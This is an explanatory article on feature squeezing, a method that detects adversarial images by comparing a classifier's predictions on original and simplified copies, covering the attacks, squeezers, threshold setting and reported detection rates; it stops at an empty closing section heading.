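# Feature squeezing: detecting adversarial inputs by comparing a model's predictions

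## Adversarial inputs and the idea of comparing predictions

Feature squeezing detects images that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel them. The detector runs the classifier on the image as received and on a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colour levels or with each pixel smoothed into its neighbours. If the two predictions differ by more than a set amount, the detector rejects the image as a likely attack. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) introduced the method in *Feature Squeezing* and reported that it caught most of the altered images they tested. Those images were not designed to evade the detector. Attackers who designed around it soon got past it, as did some who only made their adversarial examples stronger.

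### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and outputs a label such as "panda". Nearly all classifiers in this field are neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make the classifier get it wrong. A person usually sees nothing wrong with the altered input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that the same alteration could fool a second network trained on different images, a property called transfer. An attacker can therefore sometimes build an example on their own network and use it against one whose internals they have never seen.

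*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the usual illustration. GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When the photograph's colour values were shifted by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A defender who distrusted only low-confidence predictions would therefore have questioned the correct label and accepted the wrong one.

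One explanation for why such small changes can mislead a network is that it consists largely of weighted sums. Suppose a sum has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, and an attacker moves every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then rises by ε × m × n. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 inputs. With ε at 0.007 and m at 0.01 (an illustrative figure), the sum rises by about 10.5, although no single value has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel out.

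*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews several other explanations and leaves the question open. The weakness has persisted despite a decade of proposed defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still finds it in convolutional networks, which researchers used in nearly all the feature squeezing experiments.

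### What a classifier puts out

The last layer of the network produces one raw score, or logit, for each class, and a logit can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into a prediction vector, a list of class probabilities that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier reports the first class as its label.

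Softmax flattens out as a probability approaches 1. In that example, raising the first logit from 2 to 10 brings its probability to 0.9998, and raising it again to 20 adds less than two hundredths of a percentage point. Two images can therefore have almost the same prediction vector even if the top class's logit leads by a much wider margin for one of them. Some attacks on feature squeezing depend on that hidden margin.

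### Measuring an alteration

Researchers have several ways to measure how slightly an image has been altered. Each uses the differences between the original and altered pixel values, which usually range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change.

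Take an image of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and alter it in three ways that all have the same L1 distance:

| Altered pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

An attacker with an L-infinity limit tends to change every pixel a little, as in the top row, while one with an L0 limit changes a few pixels as much as possible. None of these norms matches human eyesight exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) when they adopted L0, L2 and L-infinity for their own attacks. L1 matters here mostly because feature squeezing uses it to compare prediction vectors. Some papers count pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, so an L-infinity limit of 16 in one paper is about 0.06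 in another.

Most of the numbers come from three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A distortion that looks small on one collection may be large on another, because the images differ in size and the networks differ in how easily they fail.

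### The attacks

Tests of feature squeezing repeatedly use five families of attack. In their basic form, all five assume full access to the network and use its gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel affects an output. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors used on the panda, takes a single step. It works on the loss, a number that is large when the prediction is far from the correct label, and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises it:

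x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and J the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the FGSM step many times at a smaller size, clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. This basic iterative method (BIM), which some papers call I-FGSM, finds finer alterations than FGSM.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which instead limits the number of pixels changed. It repeatedly selects the pixels that would most raise the target class's score at the expense of the others and changes them strongly. On MNIST, it produced the chosen wrong class 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the pixels on average.

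DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted attack that looks for the smallest L2 change to an input that changes its predicted label. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats from the new position until the label changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attacks come in L0, L2 and L-infinity versions. The L2 version hands an optimiser the task of making one quantity as small as possible:

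‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. The second, f, compares the highest logit among the other classes with the target class's logit, and it falls as the target's logit rises relative to the other. The attacker searches over values of the constant c to balance the two terms, and can raise a confidence margin to require a larger difference between the logits. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

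Attacks that change an image less tend to take longer to compute. On ImageNet photographs, Xu and colleagues needed 0.02 seconds per image for FGSM and about 20 seconds for the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack with the next class in the list as its target. The average L2 distortion was 3.0 for FGSM and 0.67 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Correcting a prediction or rejecting an input

A defender can try to make the classifier label an adversarial example correctly, or try to detect the example and refuse to classify it. He, Wei and colleagues make this distinction in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, and feature squeezing, when used as a detector, takes the second approach. Rejection is easier because the defender doesn't need to know what the image really shows. Detection also lets the defender respond to an attack. A drone that detects a doctored image can fly back to base, and the operator of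 an online service who spots failed attempts can cut off the client before one succeeds.

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples (those that fool the classifier) that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags by mistake. Either rate means little alone, because a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. The false positive rate also matters more in practice than it seems to in tests, because test sets usually contain about as many adversarial images as legitimate ones. If a service receives 100,000 images a day and 100 of them are adversarial, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would flag 90 adversarial images and 4,995 legitimate ones.

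### Prediction inconsistency

Feature squeezing is based on the idea that a legitimate image contains much more detail than anyone needs to recognise it. A handwritten 7, for example, is still recognisable in pure black and white. Removing irrelevant detail from a legitimate image should therefore leave the model's prediction roughly unchanged. An adversarial alteration consists of this kind of detail and is closely fitted to the network, so the same treatment should disrupt it and change the prediction sharply. The defender can detect an adversarial input by checking whether the two predictions differ substantially, without knowing which one is right.

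Kurakin and his co-authors had measured something close to this before feature squeezing existed. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale, and then blurred them, added noise, compressed them as JPEG files or changed their brightness or contrast. For each treatment, they measured the share of examples that had fooled the classifier but were now classified correctly. Changing brightness or contrast undid under 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples. Blur, noise and compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the examples from iterative attacks, though no treatment undid all of them.

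FGSM examples survived most often. In a companion test, Kurakin and colleagues printed the images and photographed them with a phone, using only examples that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. At the same limit of 16, 5% of the FGSM examples reverted to the correct label, against 60% of the BIM ones. So the idea had support by 2016, but mainly for fine alterations. Coarse ones survive changes to the image better, which is a problem for a detector that relies on breaking them.

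A second difficulty is that adversarial examples can transfer between networks. If an example often fools a different network, it may also fool the same network when given a simplified image. Both predictions are then wrong in the same way, so the comparison does not detect the attack. The comparison can also flag a legitimate image if simplifying it removes the detail that distinguishes two similar classes. How often each failure happens has to be measured by experiment, and it depends on the attack, the images and the operation that removes the detail.

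Xu and colleagues sorted the detectors of 2017 into three families:

- Sample statistics: the defender checks whether inputs look statistically unlike legitimate data. One such test could judge only large batches and not a single image. Another compared an image with legitimate ones inside the network, at considerable computing cost.
- Trained detectors: the defender trains a second classifier, or an extra output of the first, to tell adversarial inputs from legitimate ones. This takes many adversarial examples, and the result may recognise only the attacks it trained on.
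- Prediction inconsistency: the defender obtains several predictions for one input and measures how far they disagree.

*Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* groups the method with other detectors that compare predictions. It describes feature squeezing as easier to set up than the alternatives, because the defender can choose the threshold for disagreement using only legitimate images. Once deployed, however, the method has to run the classifier several times on every input. The most similar methods are dropout disagreement and autoencoder filtering. Dropout disagreement, from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), switches off random parts of the network and compares the resulting predictions. Meng and Chen's autoencoder filtering compares predictions before and after a second network reconstructs the image.

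### Static and adaptive attacks

A detection rate applies only to the kind of attacker it was measured against. A static attack ignores the detector, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of it. This distinction is separate from access to the classifier. In the main tests of feature squeezing, the static attacker had full access to the network and lacked only the knowledge that a detector was in use.

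An attacker who knows that a detector looks for disagreement between predictions can aim for an image that gets the same wrong label from every prediction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested this on a detector that uses dropout, comparing predictions made with different parts of the network switched off. The detector flagged 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack did not take it into account. The attack was then changed to sample several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and search for alterations that would make them agree on a wrong label. These examples fooled the defence 98% of the time.

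## How the feature squeezing detector works

Xu and colleagues posted feature squeezing as a preprint in April 2017 and presented a revised version at the NDSS security conference in 2018. The detector wraps around an existing classifier and leaves the classifier itself alone. It handles each incoming image as follows:

1. Each squeezer makes a simplified copy of the image.
2. The classifier runs on the original image and on every copy, and gives a prediction vector for each.
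3. The detector computes an L1 score for each copy, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the copy's prediction vector and the original's.
4. It keeps the largest of these scores.
5. If that score is above the threshold, it rejects the image as adversarial. Otherwise it returns the label that the classifier gave to the original image.

Written as a formula, with g for the classifier and s₁, s₂ and so on for the squeezers, the score of an image x is:

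score(x) = max over j of ‖g(x) − g(sⱼ(x))‖₁

The returned label comes from the original image, so squeezing never makes the classifier less accurate on images that pass the detector. Legitimate users are worse off only when the detector wrongly rejects their image.

A stronger squeezer tends to disrupt adversarial perturbations more, but it also changes the model's predictions on legitimate images more. Xu and colleagues chose three simple operations: bit-depth reduction, median smoothing and non-local means.

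### Bit-depth reduction

An ordinary greyscale image stores each pixel in 8 bits, which allows 256 shades. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel to one of a smaller number of evenly spaced shades. To reduce a pixel value v, between 0 and 1, to i bits:

squeezed v = round(v × (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

At i bits there are 2ⁱ shades, numbered from zero, so the highest whole number is 2ⁱ − 1. The final division returns the value to the 0 to 1 scale, so the classifier can take the squeezed image without adjustment.

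For example, at 3 bits, a pixel value of 0.38 is multiplied by 7 to get 2.66, which rounds to 3, and 3/7 is about 0.43. At 1 bit, 0.38 rounds to 0, so the pixel turns black. Reducing an image to 1 bit turns every pixel value below 0.5 black and every value above it white.

The squeezer rounds the red, green and blue values of a colour image separately, so the loss multiplies across the three. Going from 8 bits to 1 reduces the possible shades of a grey pixel from 256 to 2, but it reduces the possible colours of a colour pixel from about 16.8 million to 8. Xu and colleagues therefore used 1 bit only for the handwritten digits of MNIST. On colour images, they found any difference hard to see down to 4 bits per channel, but saw losses below that.

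The library page scio's *FeatureSqueezing* describes a different version of this step, which moves each value to the centre of its interval. At 1 bit, a black pixel becomes 0.25 and a white one 1.25, so this version changes even a pure black-and-white digit, which the original formula would leave untouched. A threshold set with one version doesn't carry over to the other.

Rounding removes a small change to a pixel whenever the pixel still rounds to the same shade. MNIST is nearly ideal for this because most of its pixels are close to black or white. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 and lower a white one to 0.7, but rounding to 1 bit, with the cut at 0.5, restores both. Xu and colleagues also mention an attack by Carlini and Wagner that needs to flip only the lowest bit of each pixel. On the 0–255 scale, the 1-bit cut falls between 127 and 128. Flipping the lowest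 bit never moves a pixel across that cut, so rounding removes the change completely.

Colour photographs are less favourable because their pixels take values all along the scale. At 5 bits, neighbouring shades lie 1/31, or about 0.032, apart. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by 0.008 and the original values are spread evenly. About three quarters of the pixels round to the same shade as before. The remaining quarter cross a boundary and jump by the full 0.032, four times as far as the attacker moved them. On average these jumps make up for the changes that rounding erased, so rounding scrambles the alteration more than it removes it. This may still break a finely fitted alteration, but it is a much weaker guarantee than the one on MNIST. MNIST is particularly well suited to feature squeezing, according to He and colleagues, because its images are nearly black and white and have large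 areas of a single shade.

Rounding does not undo large changes to a pixel's value. The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack altered only about 5% or 6% of the pixels in an MNIST image, but the largest change averaged 0.996, nearly the full range from black to white. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 1-bit rounding restored the correct label to every L-infinity Carlini-Wagner example on MNIST and to none of the L0 ones.

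### Median smoothing

Median smoothing deals with those isolated large changes by sliding a small window across the image and replacing each pixel with the median of the values in the window. The image keeps its size, but neighbouring pixels become more alike.

The detector's final configurations all use a median filter with a window of 2 by 2 pixels, which has no central pixel and no single middle value. Xu and colleagues used the filter in SciPy, a scientific software library for Python, which places the pixel being filtered at the lower right of the window. The window therefore also covers the pixels to the left, above and to the upper left. At the edges of the image, the filter fills the missing places with a mirror image of the pixels inside. The filter code, by Verveer, sorts the four values and returns the third smallest, which is the larger of the two middle values.

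Suppose the window holds 0.10 and 0.12 in its upper row and 0.14 and 0.16 in its lower row. The third smallest value is 0.14, so the filter changes the lower-right pixel from 0.16 to 0.14. If an attacker turns the upper-right pixel white, changing it from 0.12 to 1.0, the sorted values become 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 1.0, and the filter returns 0.16. The input pixel changed by 0.88, but the output changed by only 0.02. An average would have risen from 0.13 to 0.35 because it includes the extreme value that the median discards.

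The protection fails if the attacker changes enough pixels in the same window. If the upper-left pixel also turns white, the third smallest value is 1.0 and so is the output. Because the filter takes the greater of the two middle values, two white pixels are enough to turn the output white, but it takes three black ones to turn it black. A straight white line one pixel wide therefore comes out two pixels wide, and a black line of the same width disappears. A 3 by 3 window treats black and white equally, but it erases such thin lines of either color because they fill only three of its nine places, which is a real drawback for handwritten digits.

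Median smoothing has little effect on a change that covers the whole window. If all four pixels in a 2 by 2 window rise by 0.1, so does their median. The BIM attack alters about half of the pixels in an MNIST image, many of them next to each other. The classifier labelled 9% of the BIM images correctly without squeezing, 14% after a 3 by 3 median and 87% after 1-bit rounding. But it labelled 59% to 67% of the L0 Carlini-Wagner examples correctly after the 3 by 3 median and none after rounding.

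According to He and colleagues, reducing the colour depth eliminates small changes to many pixels, and smoothing eliminates large changes to a few. This division is less clear on colour images. On CIFAR-10, 2 by 2 median smoothing alone restored the correct label to at least 83% of the Carlini-Wagner examples of every type, including those that alter nearly every pixel. Those alterations are very small, with a largest change of around 0.013 on average in the L-infinity version, and apparently even light smoothing disrupts them.

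### Non-local means

The median filter uses only the nearest pixels, while non-local means also uses similar patches from further away in the image. Xu and colleagues used code from OpenCV, a computer-vision library whose tutorial *Image Denoising* explains the reasoning. If the same small patch appears several times in an image, each time with different random noise, averaging the patches cancels much of the noise and keeps what they have in common. The filter preserves edges better than an ordinary blur because it averages edge patches mostly with other edge patches.

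The non-local means filter compares the patch at each position with other patches in a surrounding area, gives more weight to similar ones, and replaces the original patch with the weighted average. Xu and colleagues write the filter's settings as three numbers, so "non-local means (11-3-4)" has a search window of 11 by 11 pixels, patches of 3 by 3 pixels and a filter strength of 4.

A larger search window gives the filter more patches to average, but the running time grows with the window's width, according to OpenCV's *Denoising* reference page. The patch size sets how much of the surroundings must match. The strength controls how readily the filter averages patches that differ, so a high value removes more noise but also more real detail. OpenCV recommends a search window of 21 and patches of 7, and its tutorial uses a strength of 10. The detector's settings are much milder. For colour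 images, the filter first converts them to CIELAB, a format that separates lightness from colour, and then cleans the two parts separately.

The cancelling argument depends on the noise being random, with an average of zero. Adversarial alterations are not random, and if an attack changes similar patches in similar directions, averaging them would keep part of the change. The theory behind the filter is therefore a reason to try it on adversarial examples, but doesn't guarantee that it will work on them.

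### The L1 score and the maximum rule

Suppose a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and ship) receives a picture of a cat that an attacker has altered to look like a dog to the network. The predictions might be:

| Version of the image | Cat | Dog | Ship | L1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as received | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |
| After 5-bit rounding | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| After 2 by 2 median | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

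Rounding barely disturbs the attack, but the median filter defeats it. The filter changes the predicted probability by 0.80 for cat, 0.80 for dog and 0 for ship, so its score is 1.6. The joint detector compares this score with the threshold because it is the larger of the two.

The L1 score gives more information than checking whether the labels agree, because it rises even when the classifier loses confidence but keeps the same label. It can also stay low when the label changes, if the classifier was undecided to begin with. For example, going from 0.51 cat and 0.49 dog to the reverse gives a score of only 0.04.

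The detector takes the maximum score because the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. If rounding catches one type of alteration and the median catches another, averaging would dilute the high score from the squeezer that worked. With the maximum, one strong disagreement is enough to flag the image. But each added squeezer also gives a legitimate image another chance to set off the detector, so the threshold may have to go up to keep false alarms at the same level. Xu and colleagues used the same threshold for all the squeezers in a joint detector and expected separate thresholds to do better.

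The April 2017 preprint also compared the predictions for the squeezed copies with each other, so two squeezers gave three scores. The extra comparison can matter when the prediction for the original lies between those for the two copies, because the distance between the copies' predictions can then be up to twice the larger of the other two distances. The NDSS version compares each copy only with the original.

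### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the defender runs the detector on legitimate images, sorts the scores, and chooses the value that 5% of them exceed. In EvadeML-Zoo, the code that Xu and colleagues released, the user sets the false positive rate (0.05 in the MNIST example) rather than the threshold.

Earlier versions of the method instead chose the threshold that correctly sorted the most images in a mixture of legitimate and adversarial ones. In the April preprint, this gave 0.3076 for 1-bit rounding against FGSM on MNIST, 0.5503 for a 3 by 3 median filter against JSMA, and 0.3612 for the two squeezers together against both attacks. A month later, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, got 0.1147 on MNIST and 0.7423 on CIFAR-10 for a 2 by 2 median filter. The CIFAR-10 threshold rejected 20% of legitimate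 images, because this procedure counted a false alarm no more heavily than a missed attack. The resulting thresholds also depend on which attacks the defender included in the mixture.

The NDSS version fixed the false positive rate first, and Xu and colleagues split the images in half, with one half for choosing the threshold and the other for checking it. These are the final joint detectors:

| Images | Squeezers | Threshold | False positives in the second half |
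|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median | 0.0029 | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median, non-local means (13-3-2) | 1.1402 | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median, non-local means (11-3-4) | 1.2128 | 8.33% |

The 5% false positive rate was a target on the first half of the images, and the ImageNet detector missed it by a fair margin on the second half. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only legitimate images, but they used attack data to choose the squeezers. They tried several combinations on each collection and kept the one that detected the most adversarial examples across all their attacks.

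The MNIST threshold is about 400 times lower than the other two because the squeezers disturb legitimate digits very little. To stay under 5% false positives, 1-bit rounding alone needed a threshold of 0.0005, the 2 by 2 median 0.0029, and the 3 by 3 median 0.039. The joint detector, which combines 1-bit rounding with the 2 by 2 median, also ended up at 0.0029, so adding the rounding did not noticeably raise the threshold.

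The squeezers noticeably reduce the classifier's accuracy on colour images. The 2 by 2 median filter lowered accuracy on legitimate CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%, so smoothing alone changed the label of at least one image in twenty. A detector allowed to reject only one legitimate image in twenty has to tolerate disagreements about as large as those, which puts its threshold above 1 on a scale with a maximum of 2.

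Recent work still uses feature squeezing as a standard point of comparison, though with varying settings. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) calls it one of the most well-established detectors that compare filtered copies of an image. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a version with fewer squeezers than the original, only the 2 by 2 median, and a threshold set at a 20% false positive rate, four times the original target. Its detection rates and those from 2018 therefore describe rather different detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) notes more generally that detectors of this type often depend on how well someone has tuned the threshold.

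### What a threshold permits

A threshold on the L1 score is hard to interpret directly, but it translates into a demand on the attacker. Suppose the classifier is fully confident in a wrong class on the original image, with probability 1 there and 0 everywhere else. On a squeezed copy, the wrong class gets probability q. The difference for that class is 1 − q. The other classes started at zero and now share the remaining 1 − q, so together they add the same amount again:

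L1 score = (1 − q) + (1 − q) = 2 × (1 − q)

The image passes a threshold t if this score is no greater than t, which gives:

q ≥ 1 − t/2

With a joint detector, every squeezed copy has to meet this condition. The last column below expresses the condition in logits, the raw scores before softmax, assuming one rival class has all the remaining probability. The lead over that class is then ln(q / (1 − q)).

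| Threshold | Where it comes from | Lowest probability allowed on the wrong class | Lead over one rival, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0029 | MNIST, NDSS version | 0.9986 | 6.5 |
| 0.3076 | MNIST, April 2017 preprint | 0.846 | 1.7 |
| 1.1402 | CIFAR-10, NDSS version | 0.43 | −0.3 |
| 1.2128 | ImageNet, NDSS version | 0.39 | −0.4 |

On MNIST, the attacker has to keep the classifier almost completely certain of the wrong digit on both squeezed versions of the image. The older threshold of 0.3076 required much less certainty, and Xu and colleagues and their critics later disagreed over which threshold to use.

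With the CIFAR-10 threshold, the detector can accept an image even if the wrong class's probability falls to 0.43 on a squeezed copy. The other 0.57 can go entirely to the correct class, which then becomes the predicted label for that copy. Even if the model classifies all three squeezed copies correctly, the detector can still accept the adversarial image and return the wrong label from the original. ImageNet has the same gap, slightly wider.

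When an attack is less confident, squeezing can shift the prediction even further toward the correct class without setting off the detector. Suppose the model assigns an adversarial image a probability of 0.57 for the wrong class and 0.43 for the correct one, then assigns the squeezed copy a probability of 1 for the correct class. The L1 score is 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14, just under the CIFAR-10 threshold, so the detector misses the attack even though squeezing completely repairs the prediction. This matters for attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, such as DeepFool, whose successful examples on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 73%. If the remaining 27% lay on the correct class, the model could assign that class as much as 84% after squeezing and the image would still pass.

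Lowering the MNIST threshold from 0.3076 to the stricter 0.0029 makes it about a hundred times smaller, but raises the logit lead that the wrong class needs over a single rival only from 1.7 to 6.5. If all nine other digits tied for second place, the lead needed at the stricter threshold would be about 8.7. An attacker who can push the wrong class's logit far enough ahead on every copy of the input can therefore stay below even a tiny threshold.

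### Why the detector keeps the original image

Xu and colleagues advise against classifying only the squeezed image and skipping the comparison, even if a squeezer can restore the correct label, because an attacker could then exploit the squeezer.

Their example uses 1-bit rounding. The attacker makes an image in which every pixel is 0.49 or 0.51, so a person sees a plain grey square. The squeezer rounds 0.49 to black and 0.51 to white, which amplifies a contrast of 0.02 into the largest possible. By choosing which pixels get which value, the attacker can make the squeezed image into any black-and-white picture. If they draw a clean 3 in pixels of 0.51, the classifier will receive a perfect 3 and label it with confidence.

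The comparison catches this because the classifier also runs on the grey square itself. To pass at the MNIST threshold, the prediction on that square would have to match the prediction on a crisp black-and-white 3 almost exactly, so Xu and colleagues consider such an image easy to detect. This depends on the network, since one that responded just as strongly to the faint pattern would give both versions the same prediction. But exploiting the rounding alone is no longer enough, because the attacker has to get nearly the same prediction from the original and every squeezed copy.

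### Cost

Each squeezer adds one run of the classifier. The MNIST detector runs it three times per image, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors run it four times. The runs are independent, so a machine with enough capacity can do them in parallel, and the extra computation need not add delay. Rounding and a small median filter take very little computation. Non-local means takes longer than simpler smoothing filters, according to OpenCV.

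Feature squeezing doesn't require retraining the classifier. Xu and colleagues contrast this with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples and by their estimate at least doubles the computation needed for training, and with Meng and Chen's autoencoder filtering, which requires training a second network. A defender can add feature squeezing to a classifier that someone else trained, or to one that already has another defence, as long as they can run it several times and read its full prediction vector. If they change the classifier or a squeezer, they need to set the threshold again, which only requires running legitimate images through the detector.

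## What feature squeezing caught when attackers ignored it

In its first full evaluation, feature squeezing caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits and about 85% on colour images. Xu and colleagues reported these figures in the 2018 version of their paper, for attackers who had full access to the classifier but ignored the detector. The colour figures are averages, and results varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged every example from some attacks but only a fifth of those from FGSM, the simplest attack in the test.

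### The original test

Xu and colleagues attacked a seven-layer network for MNIST, a larger network, DenseNet, for CIFAR-10, and MobileNet, a small network often used on phones, for ImageNet. Three of their eleven attacks were untargeted (FGSM, BIM and DeepFool). The other eight came from running four targeted methods (JSMA and the L0, L2 and L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attacks) with two targets each, the next class in the list and the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

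Every attack started from the first 100 images in each collection that the classifier labelled correctly. Computing time limited the number, because the slowest attack, the L0 Carlini-Wagner attack with the least likely class as its target, took 979 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. Xu and colleagues tuned the attacks to produce confident mistakes, and they rounded each altered image back to 8 bits so that it could be stored and sent as a picture. They left out DeepFool on MNIST because it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because their machine ran out of memory.

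They then added an equal number of legitimate images and kept half of the set for validation. That half holds about 50 adversarial images per attack, but fewer successful ones for attacks that often failed to fool the classifier. FGSM fooled the MNIST network on only 46% of the images, so the perfect detection rate for FGSM on MNIST is based on about 25 examples. Even when a detector flags 50 examples out of 50, a 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate extends down to about 93%.

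### What squeezing repairs

Xu and colleagues first classified the squeezed images directly, without comparing predictions, to measure how much accuracy each squeezer restores on adversarial images and how much it loses on clean ones. The adversarial column below averages over all the attacks on each collection. Accuracy in that column is above zero even without squeezing because some attacks failed.

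| Images | Squeezer | Accuracy on adversarial images | Accuracy on legitimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 13.0% | 99.43% |
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding | 62.7% | 99.33% |
| MNIST | 2 by 2 median | 48.1% | 99.28% |
| MNIST | 3 by 3 median | 55.3% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 2.3% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding | 20.6% | 94.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit rounding | 44.8% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 by 2 median | 77.3% | 89.29% |
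| CIFAR-10 | Non-local means (11-3-4) | 53.0% | 91.18% |
| ImageNet | None | 2.8% | 69.70% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding | 30.6% | 69.40% |
| ImageNet | 4-bit rounding | 52.1% | 68.00% |
| ImageNet | 2 by 2 median | 68.1% | 65.40% |
| ImageNet | Non-local means (11-3-4) | 57.1% | 65.40% |

A squeezer's effect depends heavily on the attack. On MNIST, 1-bit rounding repaired every L-infinity Carlini-Wagner example and none of the L0 ones. On CIFAR-10, the 2 by 2 median filter raised accuracy on the four sets of L0 examples, including JSMA's, from 0% to between 76% and 88%. No other squeezer tested there got above 44% on any of the four. The median filter also reduced accuracy on legitimate images the most.

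FGSM and BIM examples were the hardest to repair on colour images. With a 2 by 2 median filter, the classifier correctly labelled 38% of FGSM images and 56% of BIM images on CIFAR-10, and 22% of FGSM images and 28% of BIM images on ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues also combined 1-bit rounding with adversarial training, using all 10,000 MNIST test images. Against FGSM with ε = 0.3, an ordinary network with rounding was 93.03% accurate, and a network trained on FGSM examples of that strength was 92.38% accurate. They also trained a network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is BIM started from a random point near the original image. This network did better than rounding at strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, but at 0.4, beyond the strength used in its training, its accuracy fell to 14.84%. At that strength, rounding alone reached 87.60%, and the two together reached 94.21%. The test used only MNIST,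 the dataset best suited to rounding.

### What the joint detectors caught

The table below gives the detection rates for the joint detectors. Where a cell has two figures, the lower is for the next-class target and the higher is for the least likely class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
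| JSMA | 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | not tested |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| All successful examples | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| Legitimate images flagged | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |

A squeezer can help detect an adversarial input even when it doesn't restore the correct prediction. On MNIST, a detector using only 1-bit rounding still flagged about 56% of the L0 Carlini-Wagner examples. Its threshold was 0.0005, so a slight drop in the network's confidence in the wrong digit was enough to trigger it.

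Combining squeezers helped most on MNIST, where rounding alone caught 90.3%, the 2 by 2 median alone caught 86.8%, and the two together caught 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, the median alone caught 83.6%, and adding rounding and non-local means raised that by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the median alone caught 81.6% and the joint detector caught 85.9%.

Squeezing too hard makes a detector useless. With 1-bit rounding on CIFAR-10, the model's predictions on legitimate images changed so much that the threshold had to rise to 1.9997, just below the maximum possible score of 2. That detector caught 1.3% of the adversarial examples.

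The joint detectors also flagged 20% to 25% of the adversarial examples that failed to fool the classifier. That is well above the false positive rate, so an operator might notice some attackers before they succeed. All these rates may be slightly optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose the squeezer combinations by how well they detected these same attacks.

### The attacks that got through

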